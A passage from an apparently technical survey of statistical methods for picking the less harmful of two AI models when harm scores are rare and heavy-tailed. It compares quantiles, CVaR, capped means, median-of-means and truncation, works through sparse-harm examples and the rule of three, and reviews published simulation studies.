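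The other difference is what counts as success. A learner who wrongly favours model B keeps sampling it, eventually sees the large losses and can switch, but an evaluator who picks B after the last sample has no chance to correct the mistake. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* that a method with optimal regret may explore too slowly to be optimal for identifying the best arm.

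A regret bound also limits the probability of a wrong final choice. If the evaluator picks the model used in a randomly chosen round, the expected excess harm is the regret divided by T, and the probability of an error is at most that excess harm divided by the gap. With logarithmic regret, this bound falls roughly like 1/T, much more slowly than the exponential decline that selection algorithms achieve with a known moment bound.

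### Choosing by a quantile

An evaluator can also redefine the best model as the one with the lowest harm score at a chosen quantile, instead of the lowest mean. A quantile is defined even when the distribution has no finite moments. Shin, Broadie and Zeevi, in *Practical Nonparametric Sampling Strategies for Quantile-based Ordinal Optimization*, choose among systems by a quantile with a fixed sampling budget. For the sample quantile to converge to the true one, each system's distribution function must not be flat at that quantile, and the algorithm must keep sampling every system.

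The uncertainty of a quantile doesn't depend on the tail either. With 2,000 scores, about 100 lie above the true 95% quantile, give or take 20. So for any continuous distribution, the true quantile lies between the 120th and 80th largest scores with about 95% probability.

A guarantee still requires an assumption about how far apart the models are in probability near the quantile. A gap between the quantiles' values isn't enough. Suppose one model scores 1,000 on 4.9% of prompts and another on 5.1%, and both score zero otherwise. Their 95% quantiles are 0 and 1,000, but telling the two models apart at δ = 5% takes about 50,000 samples, and more if the percentages are closer. Glynn and Juneja give a similar example with mixtures of two normal distributions, in which the number of samples needed has no upper limit even though the quantiles remain far apart.

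Quantiles avoid the impossibility result because they ignore severity in the tail. Adding a one-in-a-million harm barely moves the 95% quantile, whether the harm is 10 million or 10 billion. If a model causes harm in less than 5% of uses, its 95% quantile is zero however severe the harm is. A quantile suits an evaluator who wants to know how bad a fairly common bad outcome is, but it doesn't measure catastrophes beyond the chosen level.

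### Choosing by conditional value at risk

CVaR depends on severity, so it has the same problem as the mean, but to a greater degree. The event that adds 10 to the mean adds 200 to the 95% CVaR, because CVaR averages over only the worst twentieth of outcomes. The fixed-budget theorem of Kagrecha and colleagues covers CVaR and any weighted sum of the mean and CVaR.

For fixed confidence, *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) presents a δ-correct algorithm that finds the model with the smallest quantile, CVaR, or weighted sum of CVaR and mean. The algorithm works for heavy-tailed scores, and its expected sample size approaches the theoretical minimum as δ goes to zero. But Kagrecha and colleagues point out that its treatment of CVaR assumes known moment bounds.

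Growing thresholds and growing blocks also work for CVaR, with some changes. Kagrecha and colleagues cap large scores at the threshold instead of counting them as zero, so the worst outcomes stay among the worst 5%. Their guarantee holds only if the threshold grows more slowly than √n. Their other estimator computes the CVaR of each block and takes the median.

### Choosing by a capped mean

A third possible target is the mean of min(X, C), where any harm above a fixed cap C counts as C. These capped scores lie between 0 and C, so the exponential guarantee for bounded scores applies to their sample mean, however heavy the tail of the original harm. The one-in-a-million event now adds at most a millionth of C to the target, so missing it in the sample causes little error.

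The guarantee covers only the capped mean, but ranking the models by uncapped mean may give a different order. In the earlier example, one model causes $1 of damage once in a hundred uses and the other causes $100,000 once in a million, so their means are one cent and ten cents per use. A cap of $1,000 lowers the second model's mean to a tenth of a cent, so it appears safer, and more data would only make the evaluator more certain of this ranking.

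Capping harm at C makes sense when the harm that matters to the decision cannot exceed C, for example because an operator's liability has a legal limit. Otherwise, using the cap means judging that a harm of 100C is no worse than a harm of C. Evaluators should make that judgment openly and before they see the scores, since the cap can determine which model is chosen. A truncated mean with a fixed threshold involves a similar judgment, but its users may think they are still estimating the ordinary mean.

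### Infinite means

If a model's harm has a power-law tail with an index of 1 or less, its mean harm is infinite. When only one of two models has an infinite mean, the other has the lower mean harm, although no finite sample can establish this. When both means are infinite, comparing them cannot rank the models.

The estimators still return numbers in this case, but the evaluator's choice of threshold or block size determines them. For a Pareto score with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 0.8, the expected truncated mean is 6 with a threshold of 100 and 21 with a threshold of 10,000. The median of a block average grows roughly like the fourth root of the block size, so blocks of 10,000 scores give an estimate about three times as high as blocks of 100. Two evaluators with the same data but different thresholds or block sizes could rank the same models differently, and neither ranking would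 be more accurate.

Zhong and colleagues handle scores without a mean by reversing median-of-means. They take the median of each block and then average the medians. This recovers the centre of a distribution if the noise around it is symmetric. They need to assume symmetry because, without a mean, the centre would otherwise be undefined. Harm scores have a long tail on one side only, so the average of block medians estimates something close to the ordinary median, which is zero for any model that is harmless in most uses.

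Quantiles and capped means remain well defined without a bound on the tail. If one model exceeds every level of harm less often than another, its capped mean is no higher at any cap and its quantile is no higher at any level, so the choice of cap or quantile can't reverse the ranking. If it causes moderate harm more often but extreme harm less often, the ranking depends on which cap or quantile the evaluator chooses.

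## What happens when almost every score is zero

Suppose model A causes a harm of 1 on 5% of prompts, model B causes a harm of 1,000 on 0.1% of prompts, and both score zero on the rest. A's mean harm is 0.05 and B's is 1, so B is 20 times as harmful on average even though it causes harm a fiftieth as often. An evaluator tests each model on 1,000 prompts and picks the one with the lower estimated mean harm. The error rates below are calculated for this example, not taken from a published experiment.

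### One severe harm in a thousand prompts

A single harmful output raises B's average to at least 1, while A's average stays close to 0.05. The sample mean therefore leads to the wrong choice only if B's sample contains no harmful output, which has probability 0.999^1000, or 37%.

For median-of-means, the evaluator splits each sample into 25 blocks of 40 outputs. A block contains one of B's harmful outputs with probability 3.9%, so on average only about one block does. B's estimate is zero unless at least 13 blocks contain a harmful output, which happens about twice in a trillion samples. A's blocks contain two harmful outputs each on average, and its estimate is usually 0.05. The evaluator therefore picks B almost every time, including the 63% of cases in which the sample contains clear evidence against B. Using fewer blocks helps only a little, since with three blocks the evaluator still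 picks B 80% of the time.

The truncated mean fails in the same way, even if the evaluator supplies the correct moment bound. B's mean squared score is 1,000. With that bound and δ of about 5%, so that ln(1/δ) = 3, the rule of Bubeck and colleagues sets the threshold for the t-th score at √(1,000t/3). The threshold is 577 at the 1,000th score and reaches 1,000 only at the 3,000th, so every harmful output of B before then counts as zero.

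If the evaluator instead applies one threshold to the whole sample, the threshold also reaches 1,000 at 3,000 prompts. This sample size does not depend on the severity of the harm. For a harm of size M with probability p, the mean squared score is pM², so the threshold √(pM²n/ln(1/δ)) reaches M when n = ln(1/δ)/p. At that sample size, the chance that the sample contains no such harm is about δ. The single-threshold estimator therefore discards the harm as long as the sample has more than about a δ chance of missing it.

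Estimators that reduce a large score without removing it do better. Given B's true standard deviation, Catoni's estimator counts a score of 1,000 as about 760, so one harmful output is still enough to show that B is worse. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (Orenstein, 2019) proposes taking the median of many randomly weighted averages of the whole sample. Every score contributes to every average, so one harmful output in 1,000 gives B an estimate of about 0.7, which is also enough to show that B is worse.

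| Estimator | Wrong choice with 1,000 prompts per model | Prompts per model for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 37% | 3,000 |
| Catoni, with B's true standard deviation | 37% | 3,000 |
| Bayesian median of means | 37% | 3,000 |
| Truncated mean, one threshold | almost 100% | 3,000 |
| Truncated mean, rising threshold | almost 100% | 6,000 |
| Trimmed mean, five scores dropped at each end | 99.9% | 10,500 |
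| Median-of-means, 25 blocks | almost 100% | 27,000 |

None of the alternatives beats the sample mean here. When B's sample contains only zeros, every estimator in the table returns zero.

### Why the guarantee still holds

These errors do not contradict the median-of-means theorem. B's standard deviation is 31.6, so with 25 blocks of 40, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 2 × 31.6/√40, or about 10, at least 95.6% of the time. An estimate of 0 for a true mean of 1 is well within that margin. For the two models' margins to add up to less than the gap of 0.95, each model needs at least about 112,000 prompts.

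No estimator could offer a much more useful guarantee at 1,000 prompts. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that for any estimator, some distribution with standard deviation σ produces an error above σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. For B's standard deviation and δ = 5%, this bound is 1.7, more than B's mean. The proof uses two distributions much like B's. Both are zero except for a rare value, which is c in one and −c in the other. When the sample contains only zeros, it is impossible to tell which of the two it came from.

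*Optimality in Mean Estimation* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an error formula that fits B's case more closely. The formula trims a share 0.45 ln(1/δ)/n of the distribution, starting with the values furthest from the mean, and adds the resulting change in the mean to a term for the spread of what remains. With 1,000 prompts and ln(1/δ) = 3, the trimmed share is 0.135%, which covers all of B's harmful outputs. Trimming them lowers B's mean from 1 to 0 and leaves no spread, so the error scale is 1 instead of 10.

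Dang and colleagues prove that the error of median-of-means is at most a constant multiple of this scale. They also prove that a given distribution has a similar one that the sample cannot reliably distinguish from it, and that no estimator can do much better on both. These results do not make median-of-means a good choice for comparing A and B, because they ignore constant factors, and Dang and colleagues note that the estimator's large variance makes it inadvisable in practice.

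### How the errors fade with more prompts

Median-of-means detects B's harm only when most blocks contain a harmful output. A block of N outputs has a 0.999^N chance of containing none, which falls below one half at N = 693. With 25 blocks, that requires about 17,300 prompts per model.

| Prompts per model | Block size | Sample mean wrongly picks B | Median-of-means wrongly picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
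| 1,000 | 40 | 37% | almost always |
| 3,000 | 120 | 5% | almost always |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1 in 22,000 | 96% |
| 17,325 | 693 | 3 in 100 million | 50% |
| 27,000 | 1,080 | less than 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | less than 1 in a billion | 5 in a million |

For any harm with a small probability p, the threshold is about 0.69/p outputs per block. For a harm that occurs once in a million outputs, that is about 693,000 outputs per block, or 17 million prompts for 25 blocks. At δ = 1%, the standard rule uses 37 blocks instead of 25, which raises B's threshold from 17,300 to 25,600 prompts.

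Orenstein points out that users have little guidance on how many blocks to use. For sparse scores, the right number depends on how often the severe harm occurs, and a sample too small to contain that harm gives almost no information about its frequency.

### What a sample without harm shows

If a model causes harm with probability p, the chance that n outputs in a row are harmless is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

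n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n harmless outputs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 3/n, because if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples of n outputs would contain no harm. After 1,000 harmless outputs, the limit is 0.3%, three times B's actual rate.

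The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming zero mortality for new endoscopic operations. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, plan studies using the exact limit, which is 1 − α^(1/n) for a confidence level of 1 − α. For example, up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. By the same formula, an evaluator needs 2,995 outputs, all harmless, to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and 4,603 for 99%.

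The rule limits how often harm occurs, but limiting a model's mean harm also requires a cap on how severe a harm can be. If that cap is 1,000, then 1,000 harmless outputs from B limit its mean harm to about 3, which is 60 times A's mean. The rule also doesn't rank the models, because A's sample contains no score of 1,000 either, so the same limit applies to how often A might cause harms that severe.

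Quigley, Revie and Dawson warn against comparing this limit for one option with an ordinary estimate for another in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. In one example, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in an avoidable death, and a hospital using a new procedure has had none among 50 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 6%, which makes the new procedure look possibly worse. They suggest estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when no events have occurred in n cases, which gives 0.8%. For B, this would be 0.04%, or a mean harm of 0.4 if the evaluator knows that the harm is 1,000 when it occurs. That is more than A's 0.05, but the evaluator would have to add the same 0.4 to A's estimate unless they have reason to believe that A can't cause this harm.

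Such reasons must come from outside the sample. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the data with prior knowledge in a Bayesian calculation. Suppose A cannot access the tool that leads to the harm of 1,000, while earlier versions of B caused that harm about once in 1,000 outputs. If the evaluator gives this record the same weight as 1,000 new outputs, 1,000 harmless outputs from B halve the expected rate to 1 in 2,000. B's expected harm is then 0.5, ten times A's, so the evaluator picks A even though B caused no harm in the sample. This conclusion depends heavily on the weight given to the old record, and Winkler and colleagues show that even priors meant to be neutral give very different answers when the sample contains no events.

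They also show that a cautious limit can be the wrong number to use in a decision. An experimental screening test had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when one author's daughter became the first to test positive. Their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate gave her a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. The rule of three overstated that rate and so lowered the estimate of her chance to 1.8%.

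### When the extreme scores are mistakes

Now suppose B's outputs were all harmless and the scores of 1,000 are errors, perhaps because an automated judge misread a quoted sum of money as a loss. B's true mean is zero, so B is the safer model. An evaluator who uses the sample mean wrongly rejects B whenever the sample contains an error, which happens 63% of the time with 1,000 prompts and 95% with 3,000. Median-of-means almost always leads to the right choice at both sample sizes.

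Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, treats contamination and heavy tails as separate problems. Under contamination, some of the data comes from another source, such as a data curator's errors or an attacker. Under heavy tails, the distribution itself produces the outliers, which "occur naturally as part of the data", as *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation* (2023) puts it. Extreme values contribute to the true mean under heavy tails but not under contamination.

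The two problems require different block sizes. If mistakes affect a share ε of n scores, they can spoil at most εn blocks, so the evaluator needs more than twice that many blocks to ensure that most contain no mistakes. *Sparse Mean Estimation in Adversarial Settings via Incremental Learning* (2023) uses 3εn + 32 ln(1/δ) blocks. For 27,000 prompts, ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, that is 177 blocks of about 153 scores. With only 25 blocks, most would probably contain a mistake, and the evaluator would wrongly reject B 95% of the time. Most blocks contain a score of 1,000 once they are longer than 693 scores, so blocks should be longer than that if the scores of 1,000 are real and shorter if they are mistakes.

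The scores alone cannot show which case applies, because they are the same in both. *Sparse Mean Estimation in Adversarial Settings via Incremental Learning* uses this kind of example to prove a general limit on accuracy. One distribution is always zero, and the other equals σ/√ε with probability ε and is otherwise zero. With σ = 31.6 and ε = 0.1%, the rare value is 1,000, so the second distribution is B's. If up to 0.1% of scores may be corrupt, corrupted data from a harmless model can look exactly like data from B. The true means are 0 and 1, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, however large the sample.

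In general, this unavoidable error is proportional to σ√ε when the evaluator knows only a bound on the variance. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) notes that a truncated mean achieves this rate, the best possible. The evaluator therefore cannot determine whether B is safe, even with an optimal estimator.

An estimator can return zero for B even if it provably withstands heavy-tailed outliers. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) proves that any estimator that withstands adversarial corruption also withstands heavy-tailed outliers, provided that the data are independent draws from one distribution. An estimator withstands outliers in this sense if its error stays within a bound that depends on the spread of the data. With 1,000 prompts, even the best such bound is larger than B's mean, so the error from returning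 zero is within the bound.

### Reading the extreme outputs

Someone therefore has to look at the outputs behind the extreme scores. This takes little work when almost every score is zero, since B produces about one score of 1,000 in every 1,000 prompts. The reviewer can correct any scores that are wrong, and the evaluator can then average all the scores.

If a share r of B's extreme scores is real, B's true mean is r, so B is more harmful than A whenever more than one in twenty is real. B can therefore be the more harmful model even if most of its extreme scores are mistakes. If a reviewer checks ten of them and all are mistakes, r could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. By Carter and Woolson's formula, bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 mistakes in a row, and collecting that many extreme scores would take about 59,000 prompts. A reviewer who finds a common cause,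 such as a bug that explains all of these scores, can reach a conclusion much sooner.

Reviewing only the high scores misses severe harms that the judge scored as zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. If a judge detects only half of the severe harms, 1,000 scores of zero provide about as much evidence as 500 reliable ones, and the rule-of-three limit doubles to 0.6%. A later section covers how often automated judges make either kind of error.

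### When limiting extreme scores helps

Robust estimators can also help when every extreme score is real, if the models have the same tail. Suppose both A and a third model, C, cause a harm of 1,000 on 0.1% of prompts. On the other prompts, A causes a harm of 1 for 5% of them and C for 10%. Their means are about 1.05 and 1.10, so A is safer. With 1,000 prompts each, which model has the lower sample mean depends mostly on which happens to produce fewer of the severe harms, and the evaluator wrongly picks C about 35% of the time. With median-of-means and 25 blocks, the severe harms rarely affect the estimates, and the error rate is below 1%.

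This advantage depends on both models causing severe harms equally often. If A caused them on 0.11% of prompts instead of 0.10%, its mean would be about 1.15 and C would be the safer model, but median-of-means would still select A almost every time. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts per model can't detect such a small difference, so the assumption of similar tails needs other support, such as evidence that the severe harms come from a component both models share.

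Ignoring extreme scores is also reasonable when they account for much of the variance but little of the mean, a case that Dang and colleagues describe. A harm of 1,000 that occurs once in a million uses adds only 0.001 to the mean, but if it appears once in a sample of 1,000, it raises the sample average by 1. Leaving it out adds almost no bias relative to a gap of 0.05 between the models, but the evaluator has to know that the harm is this rare and no larger than 1,000.

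Median-of-means reliably reflects severe harms only when most blocks contain at least one. For A and B, that takes tens of thousands of prompts per model, and even then the sample mean is more reliable. The risk of choosing the less safe model is greatest when one model's mean depends on severe harms that the other lacks and most blocks contain none of them.

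## Simulations that compare the estimators

Exact calculation works for simple sparse scores, but researchers usually study other distributions by simulation. They choose each arm's distribution, so they know which arm is best, and count how often a procedure picks a different one. Kagrecha and colleagues used such simulations to compare how well plain averages, truncated averages and median-of-means find the arm with the lowest loss.

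All the experiments used successive rejects, and each was run 50,000 times at every budget. The main tests had ten arms, with one best arm and nine tied for second. The truncation threshold and the block size both grew as n^0.3, where n is the number of samples from an arm. With 1,000 samples, the threshold is about 8 and each block holds about 8 scores, and with 10,000 samples both are about 16.

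### Ten arms with the same tail

In the light-tailed test, all losses were exponential, with a mean of 0.97 for the best arm and 1 for the others. Truncated and plain averages performed about equally well, and median-of-means did worse. Truncation had little to remove, since losses above 8 contribute only about 0.3% of an arm's mean. Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the poor result for median-of-means to its small blocks, whose averages vary so much that taking their median doesn't compensate. A standard approximation for blocks of 8 exponential scores suggests that median-of-means needs about 60% more samples than the plain average to reach the same precision.

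The heavy-tailed test reversed this result. The losses followed a Lomax distribution, which is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero:

P(X > x) = (1 + x/λ)⁻ᵃ for x ≥ 0.

Here a is the tail index, also called the shape, and λ sets the scale. With a shape of 1.8, the variance is infinite. The best arm had a mean of 0.9 and the others a mean of 1. Both robust methods made clearly fewer errors than the plain average. By the one-large-score approximation, a single huge loss makes the best arm's plain average exceed 1 in about 2% of samples of 10,000 losses, and making each sample ten times as large only reduces this to about 0.35%.

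The same pattern appeared when the target was the 95% CVaR. With exponential losses and CVaRs of 2.85 and 3.00, taking medians over blocks did worst. With Lomax losses of shape 2 and CVaRs of 2.55 and 3.00, both robust methods beat the plain estimate.

The Lomax tests are favourable to median-of-means because all ten arms have the same shape, so each is a scaled copy of the others. Multiplying every loss by a constant multiplies the median-of-means by the same constant. The estimate therefore falls below the true mean by the same percentage for every arm, and this bias cannot change their order. Truncation reduces the gap between the best arm and the others, because the threshold is the same for all arms and removes more from those with larger losses. With 1,000 samples per arm, the expected truncated means are about 0.69 for the best arm and 0.75 for the others, a gap of about 0.06 instead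 of 0.1. In this test, truncation evidently reduced random error by enough to outweigh the smaller gap.

The shared bias is probably large. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) tests median-of-means on simulated Lomax data with shape 4, which have a much lighter tail. The typical error hardly depended on the number of blocks until that number passed √n, after which bias made the error grow. With 10,000 samples, blocks of n^0.3 scores give about 630 blocks, well above the √n of 100.

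For CVaR, such small blocks change what the estimator measures. The worst 5% of a block of 16 scores is less than one score, so the block's estimated CVaR is its largest score. The median of these largest scores is close to the 96% quantile, which doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond it are. An arm needs about 22,000 samples before its blocks hold more than 20 scores. This did not hurt the results when all the arms had the same shape, because any quantile ranks scaled copies of one distribution correctly.

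### Arms with different tails

Kagrecha and colleagues also ran two tests in which the best arm's tail differed from the others'. Both tests used a weighted sum of mean and CVaR as the objective.

In one test, the mean had a weight of 0.9 in the objective, and the best arm had a heavier tail than the others. It had a shape of 2, a mean of 0.85 and a CVaR of about 6.75, while the other arms had a shape of 2.75, a mean of 1 and a CVaR of about 6.42. Truncated averages did well, especially when the threshold grew slowly, and medians over blocks did exceptionally well. Both methods underestimate harm most for heavy-tailed arms, which here made the best arm look even better than it was. With a threshold of n^0.3 for both mean and CVaR and 10,000 samples per arm, the gap between the expected estimates of the objective is 0.19, compared with a true gap of 0.10.

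In the other test, CVaR had a weight of 0.9 and the best arm had the lighter tail. Growing the threshold slowly now made the results worse, and medians over blocks did poorly. The distributions explain why, and the last two rows of the table give the expected or typical value of each estimate, calculated for the exponent of 0.3 used in the earlier tests.

| | Best arm (shape 2.75) | Other arms (shape 2) |
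|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 95% quantile | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| 95% CVaR | 2.55 | 3.00 |
| CVaR with capped scores, 10,000 samples | 2.52 | 2.82 |
| Median of block CVaRs, 10,000 samples | 1.50 | 1.46 |

The more dangerous arms have a slightly better mean, median and 95% quantile. They are worse only in about the worst 3% of outcomes, but those outcomes determine the CVaR. Capping the scores reduces the CVaR gap from 0.45 to about 0.3 and keeps the arms in the correct order. The median of block CVaRs reverses the order, so at this sample size it usually ranks the more dangerous arms as safer.

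An evaluator has the same problem when choosing between a steady model, which often causes small harms, and a model that usually causes less harm but occasionally fails severely. The severe failures make the second model worse overall, but the robust estimators limit the influence of those scores. The sparse example in the previous section is an extreme case, where the dangerous model's other scores were all zero.

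The good result with a heavy-tailed best arm is therefore weak evidence for the robust methods. A rule that always picked the arm with the heaviest tail would make no errors in that test, but it would choose wrongly every time in the other test. An evaluator could benefit from the bias only by knowing beforehand that the model with the heavier tail is the safer one.

*Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, an earlier version of the same research, has a simpler example that uses the mean alone. One arm had Pareto losses with shape 1.9 and a mean of 1, and the other had exponential losses with a mean of 0.9, so the exponential arm was better. The experiment tried three growth rates for the truncation threshold. The gaps below are calculated from the two distributions:

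| Threshold | Value at 1,000 samples per arm | Gap between the expected estimates (true gap 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| n^0.4 | 16 | 0.058 |
| n^0.5 | 32 | 0.077 |
| n^0.7 | 126 | 0.093 |

The thresholds that grew more slowly produced more errors than a truncated algorithm that was given a moment bound and the gap. With a threshold of n^0.7, the two algorithms were indistinguishable. The exponent of 0.3 used in the later experiments would have left a gap of only about 0.02 at this sample size.

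A faster-growing threshold helps preserve the order of the arms, but it also makes truncation rarer. The same paper reports a test with five Pareto arms of shape 3 and five exponential arms. The best arm was a Pareto arm with a mean of 0.9, and the others all had a mean of 1. A threshold of n^0.75 did almost as well as the algorithm that was given the moment bound. That threshold is 178 at 1,000 samples, and a Pareto loss with shape 3 and a mean of 1 exceeds it about once in 19 million draws, so the truncated average was almost always identical to the plain one. The paper does not include plain averages in either comparison, so these tests cannot show that truncation improved the choice.

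### A threshold set from slightly wrong constants

Kagrecha and colleagues also tested what happens when an algorithm relies on inaccurate information about the tail. The goal was to find the arm with the lowest CVaR among ten. Five arms had Lomax losses with shape 2 and a CVaR of 3.00. The other five had exponential losses, with a CVaR of 2.55 for the best arm and 3.00 for the rest.

The specialised algorithm capped losses at

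(4B/(0.05Δ))^(1/(p−1)),

where B is an assumed bound on the moment of order p and Δ is the assumed gap. One version used p = 1.9, B = 0.057 and Δ = 0.45, which the paper treats as correct. Another used p = 2, B = 0.05 and Δ = 0.6. The changes look small, but the second version performed very poorly.

All three changes lower the cap, and together they halve it from 13.1 to 6.7. The cap barely affects the exponential arms, but it removes much of the Lomax arms' tail:

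| Version | Cap | CVaR of the Lomax arms after capping | Lead of the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 3.00 | 0.45 |
| Constants treated as correct | 13.1 | 2.79 | 0.24 |
| Slightly wrong constants | 6.7 | 2.60 | 0.05 |
| Slightly wrong constants plus T^0.3, at T = 10,000 | 22.5 | 2.88 | 0.33 |

With the wrong constants, the best arm's lead is only about a tenth of its true size, and a slightly lower cap would have reversed the order. Detecting a lead this small with the same reliability would take roughly a hundred times as many samples if the spread of the scores stayed the same.

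The last row shows the repair described earlier, which adds a slowly growing term to the cap. With the same wrong constants, the repaired algorithm did nearly as well as the version whose constants were treated as correct. Its cap is higher than those of the unrepaired versions once the total budget reaches about 500 samples.

However, the value of B in the supposedly correct version is too low to be a valid moment bound. Four of the exponential arms have a mean loss of about 0.75, so their moment of order 1.9 must be at least 0.75^1.9, or 0.58, which is ten times the stated bound. For the Lomax arms the moment is about 2.7, which gives a cap of about 970 in the formula. For p = 2 no bound is valid, because a Lomax loss with shape 2 has an infinite second moment. Both caps in the experiment are therefore far below the level the theory requires. The experiment still shows how much the choice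 can depend on the cap, but it doesn't show how an algorithm with a valid bound would perform.

If the assumed B had been too high or the assumed gap too small, the cap would have been higher, which would have made the estimates noisier but kept more of the Lomax arms' tails. An evaluator who is unsure about the constants and mainly worried about overlooking severe harm therefore has reason to err towards a higher cap.

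### Tests on financial data

Yu and colleagues report that their two truncation-based algorithms were effective on both synthetic and real financial data. The financial data are useful because nobody chose the shape of the tail. But the task was to find the highest expected payoff, and financial returns can be extreme in both directions. If large gains and large losses are about equally common, truncation removes some of each and the biases partly cancel. This cannot happen with harm scores, which are extreme in only one direction.

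### Comparisons inside an optimiser

*Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (Liu and Roberts, November 2026) compares all the main estimators, but with noise very different from harm. Liu and Roberts studied software that searches for the lowest point of a function when every evaluation is noisy. The software repeatedly compares its current point with a trial point and moves if the trial point looks sufficiently better. Each step is therefore a choice between two candidates, based on repeated noisy measurements of both.

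They compared the plain mean, the ordinary median, a trimmed mean that dropped 10% of the values at each end, and median-of-means with five blocks. They tested each method on 53 small problems, with 2 to 12 variables, and 29 larger ones, mostly with 100 variables. They ran each method ten times per problem and counted how often the software came close to the best known solution within a fixed number of evaluations.

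With normal noise, the four estimators performed about equally well. On the larger problems, with 30 evaluations per point, each solved about 65–70% of the runs. The results were similar for Student's t noise with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but a power-law tail. When the number of evaluations per point varied during the search, the median did modestly better than the others on the larger problems. So the robust estimators' much better worst-case guarantees made little practical difference as long as the variance was finite.

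The robust estimators did much better with Student's t noise with one degree of freedom (Cauchy noise), which has no mean or finite variance. On the larger problems, with 30 evaluations per point, the plain mean solved about 40% of the runs. All three alternatives solved substantially more, with the median best and median-of-means second. An average of Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, so averaging gains nothing, whether over all 30 evaluations or within blocks. Median-of-means therefore amounts to the median of five noisy values, while the ordinary median uses all 30.

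The methods differed most when computer failures were simulated. Each evaluation returned the exact value with probability 80% and −10,000 otherwise. With 30 evaluations per point, the median solved about 95% of the runs on the larger problems, while the other three methods solved 10–15%. The median is exact unless at least 15 of the 30 evaluations fail, which happens about once in 4,000 times. Dropping three values at each end usually leaves some failures in the average, because six are expected, and a block of six evaluations has a 74% chance of containing at least one failure.

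The median lost this advantage when the software set the number of evaluations by the size of its search region. It then made few evaluations early in the search, when a single failure could outweigh the correct values, and every method solved only about 10–20% of the larger problems. The best estimator can therefore depend on how an algorithm divides its samples. Successive rejects also makes its first rejections using its smallest samples, where robust estimates with a growing threshold or block size are most biased.

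These results do not support using robust estimators for harm scores, because the noise in the experiments had the same distribution at every point. An estimator that is too low by the same amount everywhere still ranks the points correctly. Liu and Roberts formally assume that the quantity the estimator converges to puts any two points in the same order as the true objective. Harm scores can violate that assumption, because one model may have a heavier tail than another.

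The failed evaluations were also mistakes, so it was correct to ignore them, but it would be wrong to ignore real harms. Liu and Roberts warn that replacing the mean with the median can change the objective. For problems defined by a mean, they suggest median-of-means if the variance is finite, or a trimmed mean if its bias can be controlled.

### The choice of distributions

With 50,000 runs, Kagrecha and colleagues estimated error rates very precisely. At an error rate of 5%, the 99.9% confidence interval is about ±0.3 percentage points. But this precision applies only to the distributions they chose, and changing the shape of one arm's distribution turned the robust methods from the best option into a poor one. In all these studies, the researchers chose distributions to illustrate or test a theory, and none fitted them to harm caused by AI models.

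The simulated losses also favour the robust methods because, unlike typical harm scores, they are practically never zero. Even a small block of exponential, Lomax or Pareto losses therefore contains some information about the size of an arm's losses. Kagrecha and colleagues did not test sparse scores, for which most small blocks contain only zeros.

Kagrecha and colleagues found truncation more stable than median-of-means, but they note that the truncation threshold's growth rate needs careful tuning. In a simulation, researchers can see which growth exponent works best because they know which model is safest. An evaluator doesn't know this, so they can't tune the exponent by counting wrong choices.

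Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a distribution to each model's observed scores and simulate the choice between models using scores drawn from those distributions. This can show whether a planned block size or threshold would hide a difference that is visible in the data. The fitted tail beyond the largest observed score would still be an assumption, so the evaluator should repeat the simulation with several tails that fit the scores about equally well. If the best estimator changes from one tail to another, the simulation is not enough to choose one.

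## Experiments that rank real language models

Several research groups have tested model selection on real language models instead of simulated distributions. They usually take a large benchmark on which every model already has scores, and treat each model's average over the whole benchmark as its true mean. They then count how often a method finds the best model using only a small part of the data. Most of these experiments measure answer quality, so higher scores are better.

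### Choosing which answers to check

Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, designed Select-LLM for cases where generating answers takes much less effort than checking them. Every candidate model first answers every query in a pool. Select-LLM then chooses which queries an expert should write correct answers for. It keeps an estimate of how likely each model is to be the best, and it picks the query on which the answers of the models most likely to be best differ most, because models that give the same answer get the same score.

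Select-LLM starts by giving all models equal probabilities. After each check, it multiplies each model's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one, and τ sets how much a single score counts. The most probable model is therefore always the one with the highest total score, and so the highest plain average, on the checked queries.

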